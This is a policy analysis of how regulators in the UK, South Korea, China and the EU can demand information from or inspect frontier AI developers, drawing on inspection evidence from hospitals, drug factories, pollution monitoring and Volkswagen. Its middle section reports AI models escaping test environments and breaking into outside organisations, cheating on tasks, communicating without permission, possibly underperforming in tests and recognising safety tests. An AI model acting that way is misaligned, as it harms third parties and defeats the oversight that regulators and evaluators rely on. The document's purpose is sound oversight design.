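The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill to test for dangerous abilities but no legal power to make a developer cooperate. It is a research organisation within a government department. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had tested over 30 models in collaboration with companies.

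This arrangement depends on the goodwill of both the developers and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days, and point out that only legislation could give it a right to see the models.

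MPs have asked for that legislation. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. Another was weak control over how companies train models and use them internally before release.

The UK government has not yet committed to a power of access. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government is considering changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services from AI agents, and looking at how organisations could report near misses. On 30 November the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)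 reports, but companies can still decline.

The UK loses more from this gap than most countries would, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British right of entry would let inspectors into a frontier laboratory, while the EU's might let them into only a sales office. But if a DeepMind employee reported that managers had hidden the results of a cyberattack test, Ofcom could not get a warrant on that ground alone, because hiding the results would not breach the Online Safety Act. The Information Commission would need a link to personal data, and the AI Security Institute would have to ask Google for permission.

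### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to a surprise audit for systemic risk than anything in EU or American law. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. The enforcement decree adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how much it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. Companies with covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

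Article 40 gives the ministry a "fact-finding" power. If the ministry suspects a breach of Article 32, or receives a report or complaint of one, it can demand materials from the company or send officials to enter its offices and examine its books, documents and other items. The ministry can use the same power to investigate breaches of the duties to label AI-generated content and to manage "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk ones.

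The Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, a general law from 2007, governs how officials carry out these visits. They must normally give written notice at least seven days in advance, but they may hand it over at the start of the visit if warning the company would defeat the visit's purpose, for instance because staff might destroy evidence. An employee's report that colleagues were deleting test logs would seem to justify an unannounced visit.

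The same general law requires officials to keep investigations to the minimum necessary and normally to visit during working hours. They cannot investigate the same company twice over the same matter unless they find new evidence of a breach, which would rule out a programme of repeated surprise visits. The ministry also cannot pick companies at random, because Article 40 requires a suspicion or a complaint.

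Article 40 does not expressly let officials make a company run its model or demonstrate an algorithm. They could read the results of past tests but might need the company's consent for a new one. It is also unclear whether they could examine a model still in internal testing. The words "life cycle" suggest that the ministry could, but the Act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so a company could argue that its duties begin when it offers the system to others.

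The penalties are weak. The Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for a company that ignores an order to stop or correct a violation. As enacted, it has no separate fine for refusing to let officials in, and Article 40 does not authorise force. A frontier developer with something serious to hide could therefore refuse entry and accept the bad publicity.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later. During this time it will not impose fines, and it will use its fact-finding power only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. It does not appear to have announced any inspection under Article 40. The best-known Korean investigation of a chatbot took place under privacy law. In 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission examined the Chinese service DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads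 in South Korea for about two months.

### China's duty to explain

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires companies to cooperate with inspections by the relevant authorities. When asked, a company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data, and how its algorithm works. It must also provide the technical support and data that inspectors need, which could plausibly include a demonstration. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. None of the American laws on frontier AI gives inspectors such a direct right to an explanation.

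Article 19 does not require advance notice, but it also does not describe a right to enter premises. The Personal Information Protection Law does allow on-site inspections. Under rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018, police officers, in teams of at least two, can enter an internet company's business premises and server rooms to check network security, and they can present the inspection notice on arrival. For remote testing, however, the police must tell the company the time and scope beforehand or publish them.

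Chinese regulators also collect information before they visit a company. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a company to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing is due within ten working days of the service's launch and must include the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The 2023 measures extended this duty to generative AI and added a security assessment. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

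The assessment can involve a visit to the developer's office. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing companies' language models with large batches of questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special team had come to the office and carried out its audit in a conference room. The company was seeking approval, so it presumably expected the visit.

These tests are mainly about content. The technical standard for the assessments calls for a pool of at least 2,000 test questions, and its risk categories include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Other Chinese laws would probably apply to a model that helped users break into banks, but no binding rule requires a developer to test for loss of control. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses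 that risk but creates no enforceable duties. The 2023 measures also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model in internal testing.

Recent changes have not filled this gap. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The new article sets state policy but does not give inspectors a new power over frontier models.

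The table compares the three countries' powers as they apply to a frontier developer.

| Country | May officials enter without notice? | Must the developer explain or demonstrate its algorithm? | Does the power cover systemic risk from general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, on suspicion: Ofcom with a warrant, the Information Commission with a short-notice demand | Yes, including a live test for Ofcom after seven days' notice | No, only online safety and data protection |
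| South Korea | Yes, on suspicion or after a complaint, if notice would defeat the purpose | It must hand over documents, but there is no express duty to demonstrate | Yes, for systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions |
| China | Yes, under police rules on network security | Yes, it must explain its training data and algorithm | Mostly no, since the rules focus on content and public services |

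## Asking before entering: requests for information and voluntary access

Regulators with a right of entry still tend to write to a company first. Ofcom and the FTC mostly do, and so did the AI Office when it first used its powers over models in August 2026. Letters take few staff. The AI Office, which had about 140 staff according to Agence Europe, wrote to more than 30 companies on three continents in a single week, and it could not have visited them all. It can also write to laboratories in California that EU inspectors may not enter. A written reply commits the company to one version of events. If a log or an employee's account later shows that the reply was false, the company may be fined for the false answer as well as for whatever it was hiding.

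### What a request can find out

Article 91 sets only a minimum for what a request must contain, and a useful request is much more specific. If a regulator asks a developer to describe how it contains models during testing, the legal department will write a general account. If the regulator asks for the network logs of a named test environment for the week of an incident, and for staff messages about them, the company has to produce records that its staff made before they knew a regulator would read them. The request should also name the model version and ask who holds the records and whether anyone has deleted any. Sending the same questions to several developers also helps, because if five supply a log of blocked escape attempts and the sixth says it keeps none, the regulator has reason to investigate the sixth.

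The European Commission might ask a company for a live feed of information, which the company would have far less opportunity to tidy up than a folder of documents. The Commission's implementing rules let it set the method and duration for information that companies share in real time through a programming interface, but they do not specify which power it would use to demand this.

Independent experts can also prompt a request. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert about a model needs a simple majority of the panel, while the panel's own requests for information need the support of only a third of its members, or 20 of the 60 experts.

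The main weakness of any request is that the company does the searching. A regulator cannot ask about an incident it has never heard of. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A request also cannot reveal what the company does not know. A developer that has never checked whether its model deliberately underperforms in tests can truthfully answer that it has no evidence of this. And if a company leaves out the worst document, the regulator may not be able to tell that the reply is incomplete.

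### "Simple request for information"

The AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The phrase has a technical meaning in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which let the Commission choose between a simple request and a formal decision. A company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for answering with false information. If the Commission issues a decision, the company must answer or risk fines and daily penalties, though it can challenge the decision in court.

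Article 91 of the AI Act contains no such choice. In the European Commission's text, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Article 101 fine for non-compliance covers any Article 91 request. The implementing rules do not distinguish between the two kinds of request either. Under the Act's wording, a large company that ignores a "simple" request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said before August that requests would "become mandatory" once the new powers began.

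In practice the Commission seems to be more patient. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and that the company risks a fine after that. A company fined for ignoring the first request could argue that the heading misled it, because elsewhere in EU law the same words mean that a reply is voluntary. It could add that Article 91 requires the letter to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not the fine for silence. Since the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, this argument might work after a first letter, but it would not work after a second letter that spelled out the duty to answer.

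### The letters of August 2026

For a year before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office asked providers for information informally. An official told MLex that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share. On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests. A Commission spokesman said they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

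Not every company got the same questions. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but said others had not, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The letters covered four subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them.
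- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers watch what people do with a model after its release.
- **Copyright.** It wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

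The copyright letters show how informal contact can lead to a formal demand. The Commission chose some of the recipients because they had failed to reply. The security questions were also clearly connected to the summer's events. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that these questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

### The summer incidents and the follow-up questions

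In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Huxiu reports that a Meta model, Muse Spark, also got into external systems during an evaluation. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its letters. The account described tests with reduced safeguards in which models cheated on their tasks, pursued goals too persistently and communicated without permission.

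OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises. Accounts differ on the timing. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, but it is unclear whether the August letters had already covered the incidents. Virkkunen first named the two companies as recipients in an interview that month, and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she mentioned only the general topics of security, external evaluation and monitoring.

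The later questions were more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents is useful because a false answer could later be disproved using logs or a former employee's account.

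Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might not decide on formal proceedings until January. Its implementing rules allow it to evaluate a model before proceedings begin, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it had announced neither an evaluation nor a visit.

Some outsiders want it to move faster. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as those about computing power and test results. This second point seems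 stronger, because a faster investigation would still rely on the companies' word if nobody could verify their answers.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Article 3 of the Act excludes pre-release research models, and Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before release. If these exclusions apply, the Commission may be unable to fine either company for the break-ins.

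Huxiu sets out the companies' case by reading three definitions together. Pre-release research models are excluded, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties on testing, security and incident reporting apply only once a model has been placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

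A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The company operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a law, but it does little to show what the Act means. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer does not supply a model when someone breaks in. The official's position would also, oddly, let the AI Office punish a developer whose containment had failed but not check the containment beforehand, when a check would do the most good.

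The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. According to the European Commission's guidance on enforcement, providers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model still in development will be among the most advanced. Neither duty makes much sense if the Act does not apply to a model until its launch. Stanciuc's report points to a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that these duties apply only to models they later release.

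Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not seem to help the Commission. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and attacking other companies was not the intended purpose of these models.

On balance, the companies' reading is better for a model they never release, but the Commission has a reasonable case for one that reaches the market later. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming the activity they want to regulate. Illinois's AI safety law lists development itself as a trigger, according to Huxiu.

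The dispute is a bigger obstacle to a fine than to requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and a failure to contain one model in testing is relevant to how securely the company keeps the rest. The Commission can therefore probably insist on answers about the incidents even if a court later decides that they fell outside the Act.

### What voluntary access yields

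A developer can also let outsiders in without a legal demand. This sometimes produces far more information than a letter would, because the evaluator can talk to staff and read internal material. But either the developer or its government can end the arrangement. In September, the White House held up the UK AI Security Institute's access to new models, saying it did so "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

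The best recent example of voluntary access comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR checked that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

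METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because METR's conclusion depends on the models' limited capabilities, it may not hold for later models. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the following month.

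Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator relying on published documents would therefore have overrated it. This is good evidence that access to internal records matters, and Anthropic deserves some credit for providing material that made it look worse. But it is a single case, and the company chose to cooperate. A developer with more to hide could refuse the review or select less damaging examples, and METR would have no legal power to demand the others.

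### The dispute over contact with METR

Voluntary access also depends on what staff feel free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

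The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

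Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had forbidden. Either way, the effect on other staff may be similar. An engineer who is unsure which facts they may share will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may not notice.

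A regulator could reduce that uncertainty. The AI Office has already asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators. It could also ask for their rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and about any disciplinary cases under those rules. Staff also have stronger legal protection when they speak to an authority. California's SB 53, for example, protects reports to the Attorney General, among others, but does not list private evaluators such as METR.

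### When a request has failed

A bad answer does not prove that a company is hiding something. For each warning sign, the table gives an innocent explanation and a next step that a regulator could reasonably take.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is late | There are many records to collect | Allow one justified extension, then send a second request that mentions the fine |
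| The answer is partial | The question was vague, or the records never existed | Name the missing document and ask whether it ever existed |
| Answers contradict each other or a published report | Different teams described different model versions | Ask for the original logs, then test the model |
| An incident comes to light that the company had not mentioned | The company had not noticed it | Ask how the company looks for incidents, then test the model |
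| A whistleblower contradicts the answer | The employee saw only part of the evidence | Secure the records before asking the company anything else |

Lateness is the weakest sign of non-cooperation. The EU's implementing rules allow the Commission to extend a deadline if the company asks before it expires and gives good reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. Sending a file that the Commission cannot open is a cruder tactic. The rules treat such a file as not received, but give the company a chance to correct it.

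Contradictions are more serious, and a regulator will find them only if it has other sources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the AI Office launched in August. One is for people who work with AI providers, one is for businesses that build products on another company's model, and one lets anyone complain about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A business customer may know, for example, that a model's safeguards stopped working for a week in September, even though the developer's reply doesn't mention the failure. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of a misleading answer.

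A credible whistleblower report is the strongest reason to stop sending written requests for information. The report may identify the records that matter and where the company keeps them. It may also supply the legal grounds for entry: specific evidence for an American warrant, reasonable suspicion for a British one, or the complaint that South Korea's ministry needs. Another request could then do harm, because a precise question might reveal who had talked and which files the company would need to delete. In the EU, however, the AI Office would still have to send a request if the model posed systemic risk.

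## Deciding whether to give notice: evidence from other inspected industries

A regulator with a right of entry still has to decide how much warning to give. Nobody appears to have compared announced and unannounced inspections of AI developers, so the evidence has to come from hospitals, drug factories, air pollution and medical devices. That evidence is mixed, but surprise seems to help most when a company has a strong reason to hide something and can hide it quickly.

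### The case for surprise and the case against

A developer that knows when inspectors are coming can delete messages, fill gaps in its records and agree with staff on what to say. It can also behave better only during the visit. China's drug regulator began surprise inspections of drug and device factories in September 2015, partly to stop manufacturers from destroying evidence, according to *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, a weekly news summary from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The regulator considers tip-offs and reports of adverse events when it decides where to inspect. Surprise inspections could also improve behaviour between visits, because a company that cannot predict the date has to keep its records and safeguards in order all year.

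On the other hand, inspectors who arrive unannounced may find that the people they need are away. At an AI developer, one engineer may be the only person who fully understands how the company monitors its models. The visit also takes staff off other work, possibly in the middle of a security incident. Inspectors may be less prepared, since they cannot ask the company for documents in advance. And a company that has cooperated voluntarily may resent the suspicion and share less in future, which matters in AI because regulators depend heavily on voluntary access.

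Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by spending weeks studying public reports, earlier filings and whistleblowers' accounts without alerting the company. There is little evidence on whether, or by how much, surprise visits reduce trust.

### Hospitals

The best-designed study found no clear benefit from surprise. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to an unannounced inspection (12 hospitals) or an announced one (11). Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors came on those two days at the announced hospitals, but about three months early at the others. Pairs of inspectors, each made up of a doctor and a nurse, checked departments against 113 indicators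 on topics such as patient identification and safe surgery.

Hospitals fell short on 3.5% of checks in announced inspections and 4.0% in unannounced ones, out of 16,202 checks. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer problems in the unannounced group to 2.5 points more. The researchers had expected hospitals to fall short on 5% of checks with notice and 10% without.

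This is good evidence against the large effect the researchers expected, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. An extra 2.5 points would mean about 70% more problems than in the announced group. Outright failures were also slightly more common without notice (1.28% against 0.90% of the checks graded on a four-point scale), though the numbers were too small to analyze separately.

A bigger limitation is that managers who knew the date had little to gain from preparing, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may have decided to do nothing. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would probably use the notice to prepare.

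The trial does weaken the objection that inspectors who arrive unannounced may not find the staff or data they need. The inspectors reported no trouble finding either, and they said hospital employees had responded positively to the visits.

Other hospital studies are less rigorous but more favourable to surprise inspections. Ehlers and colleagues cite an Australian pilot in which more organisations would have missed the accreditation threshold at short notice than at their previous inspection. Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals after a further trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

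American hospitals have had unannounced accreditation visits since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of those admitted during a visit died within 30 days, against 7.2% in the other weeks. The researchers concluded that changes in practice while inspectors are watching may affect mortality (quoted in Credentialing Resource Center, *Heard this week*, 2017). Staff could not have prepared for the date, so they probably became more careful once the inspectors had arrived. If so, inspectors may not see a normal day even when they arrive unannounced, and they may learn more from records made the week before.

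### Drug factories in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally inspects American drug factories without notice, but foreign ones may get up to 12 weeks' warning, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *In the Spotlight*. In January 2014 the FDA began an initiative in India that cut the warning to one business day or less.

The journalist Katherine Eban describes one of the first visits in a book excerpt quoted by Chemjobber (2019), a chemistry blog. Two inspectors feared that a factory in northern India had heard about their Monday visit, so they came on Sunday and went to the quality control laboratory, expecting it to be quiet. By Eban's account, they found dozens of workers backdating documents. She also reports that the rate of inspections in India ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60% under the initiative.

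That figure is hard to interpret. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* (2023) includes praise from Republican members of Congress for the initiative's exposure of falsified records, but it also says that the FDA chose sites it believed had significant problems. Inspectors who visit worse factories will find more violations with or without notice. A few strict inspectors could also account for part of the rise. New India Abroad describes a later congressional analysis of inspections in India and China, in which some inspectors found problems on nearly every visit and others rarely found any.

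The FDA ended the initiative in August 2015, after 19 months of short-notice visits. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, one reason was that the initiative lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria. The agency could not say how much difference giving less notice had made.

A second pilot, begun in March 2022, has a better design. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) explains that "unannounced" means 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour, while factories given announced inspections get at least eight weeks. By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections.

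The pilot has also shown the practical problems with unannounced inspections. On two visits, the inspectors found another country's regulator already on site. One factory had gone out of business, and another said it was not ready for an inspection. The FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit for safety reasons, whereas most inspections used to need only one. These problems were manageable, but an agency with a fixed staff will visit fewer factories if it sends two people instead of one. That matters because a study led by the economist Emily Cuddy, described by RAPS, found that factories complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection.

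In 2024 the FDA expected its final evaluation to take several more years, but in May 2025, without waiting for the results, it announced that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections. It carried out more of them in India and China in the 2026 financial year than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. There still seems to be no published comparison of what announced and unannounced inspections found.

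### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied what happens when people know the monitoring schedule. Many American stations measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a year ahead. Zou compared daily satellite readings around 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013 and found 1.6% more pollution on days when the stations were off. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution had been above the annual legal standard in the previous month, and was close to zero when the air had been clean.

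Several checks support the conclusion that people were responding to the timetable. The gap closed after a station shut down, and no gap appeared around stations that measured every day. Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaks the standard, were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitoring days. These warnings ask residents to cut pollution, for example by driving less.

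Zou's study covers predictable monitoring rather than surprise visits, but it is strong evidence that organisations with something to lose behave better on the days they expect to be monitored. It also suggests that more frequent checks could be an alternative to surprise, because stations that measured every third day showed no significant gap. More frequent checks cost more, though. The study cites official estimates from 1993 of about $21,000 a year for a station that measures every sixth day and $41,000 for one that measures daily.

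People can also interfere with the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors showed signs of strategic shutdowns. AI developers keep their own logs, so an inspector should be suspicious of a log that stops just before an incident.

### Why the results differ

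The Danish hospitals had little to lose and already met about 96% of the standards, which left few problems for a surprise visit to reveal. Many standards covered habits, such as how nurses identify patients, that managers could not easily change in a few days. American counties, by contrast, risked losing highway funding, and a local government could issue a warning the same day. An Indian drug factory risked losing access to the American market, and its staff could backdate a document in minutes.

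The first Indian initiative probably exaggerated the effect of surprise, because the FDA picked factories it found suspicious, whereas the Danish trial may have understated it by removing the consequences of a bad result.

A frontier AI developer seems more like a drug factory than a hospital, because it could face a large fine or lose the right to sell a model, and most of the evidence is digital. This comparison is a judgement, though, and auditors might find the same things with or without notice at a developer with a good safety record and honest staff.

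### Medical device audits in Europe

Europe requires unannounced audits of many medical device makers because audits announced in advance failed to catch a fraud at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after a rise in reports of ruptured implants. By then, surgeons had given PIP implants to some 300,000 women around the world.

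An unannounced audit might not have been enough to catch PIP. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. An announced audit of the purchase records might therefore have exposed PIP even if an unannounced audit of its quality manual had not.

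In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. Each audit was to last at least a day and involve at least two auditors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits a legal duty but reduced the minimum frequency to once every five years. The auditors must choose the timing at random, keep their plans from the manufacturer and test samples of the product or of material from the production line. They also make regular announced visits.

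The 2013 recommendation also suggested terms for manufacturers' contracts with these auditors. The manufacturer should tell the auditor when it will not be making the device and, if auditors need a visa, supply an invitation with the date left open. An AI developer could give an outside evaluator a similar standing right to visit, which would allow unannounced audits even where the regulator has no power of entry.

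It is unclear how well the device audits work. Neither the Commission nor the notified bodies seem to have published a comparison of findings from announced and unannounced audits. Even a clear fall in fraud would be hard to attribute to surprise, since the EU tightened its supervision of the notified bodies at the same time.

### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

Keeping the test date secret would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the company had written software for its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, for example, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times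 the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Unannounced laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, when American regulators refused to approve its next models.

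A regulator may therefore need to disguise the test as well as conceal its date. This applies to AI too, because some models can detect safety tests. Visiting the company's offices can also help, because engineers who build a product to pass a test usually leave evidence of this in code, emails or meeting notes.

### What an AI developer could change in hours

The times in the table are rough estimates, because no inspector has tried to catch a frontier developer in the act.

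| Evidence | How quickly the company could alter it | Where a trace might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and staff messages | Minutes to hours | Backups and cloud providers |
| Settings for who can reach the model's weights | Minutes | A history of changes, if the company keeps one |
| The deployed version of a model and its filters | Hours | Answers that customers have saved |
| A missing safety test | Days to weeks, to run it late | The dates on the computing jobs |
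| A training run | Weeks to months, to repeat it | The finished model and the computing records |
| Purchases of chips and computing time | Hours for the company's own copy | The supplier's accounts |
| What staff know | Managers can coach staff but cannot erase their memories | Former employees |

The first three rows are the strongest argument for giving no notice. A developer that had left its model weights open to hundreds of employees could restrict access within minutes of the inspectors' arrival. If it had switched off a safety filter to save money, it could switch the filter back on before anyone tested the chatbot.

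Drug inspectors have dealt with altered digital records for years. In July 2014, they found that someone at an Ipca Laboratories factory in India had deleted original test data and backdated results, according to FDAnews' *Inspection at India's Ipca Labs Reveals Systemic Data Manipulation*. An analyst told them that staff set back the computer's clock when a test failed. Inspectors at an AI developer should therefore compare a suspicious log with a record the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's bill. They could do this even after an announced visit if the bill was detailed enough.

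Notice does less harm for the last three rows, but it still does some. A company cannot redo a large training run in a week, but it can delete the records of what went wrong. Purchase records are safer because a second company holds a copy. PIP's silicone supplier had its own records of what it sold, and a company that sells computing time will know roughly how much a developer used. Staff knowledge is the least certain of the three. An engineer will still remember a failed safety test after a fortnight's notice, but the company's lawyers may have used some of that time to prepare the engineer for questions.

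### How much surprise adds to deterrence

Most developers will not receive a visit in a given year, so the threat of one matters as well. The following example is illustrative. A company has an annual turnover of €10 billion, and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, or €300 million. There is a 20% chance each year that inspectors will visit, which is roughly the minimum frequency for European device makers. A visit has a 50% chance of finding the breach. The company's expected fine for a year is then at most:

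0.20 × 0.50 × €300 million = €30 million

That is 0.3% of turnover. A company that cared only about the fine would gain on average by skipping safety work if doing so saved it €50 million a year.

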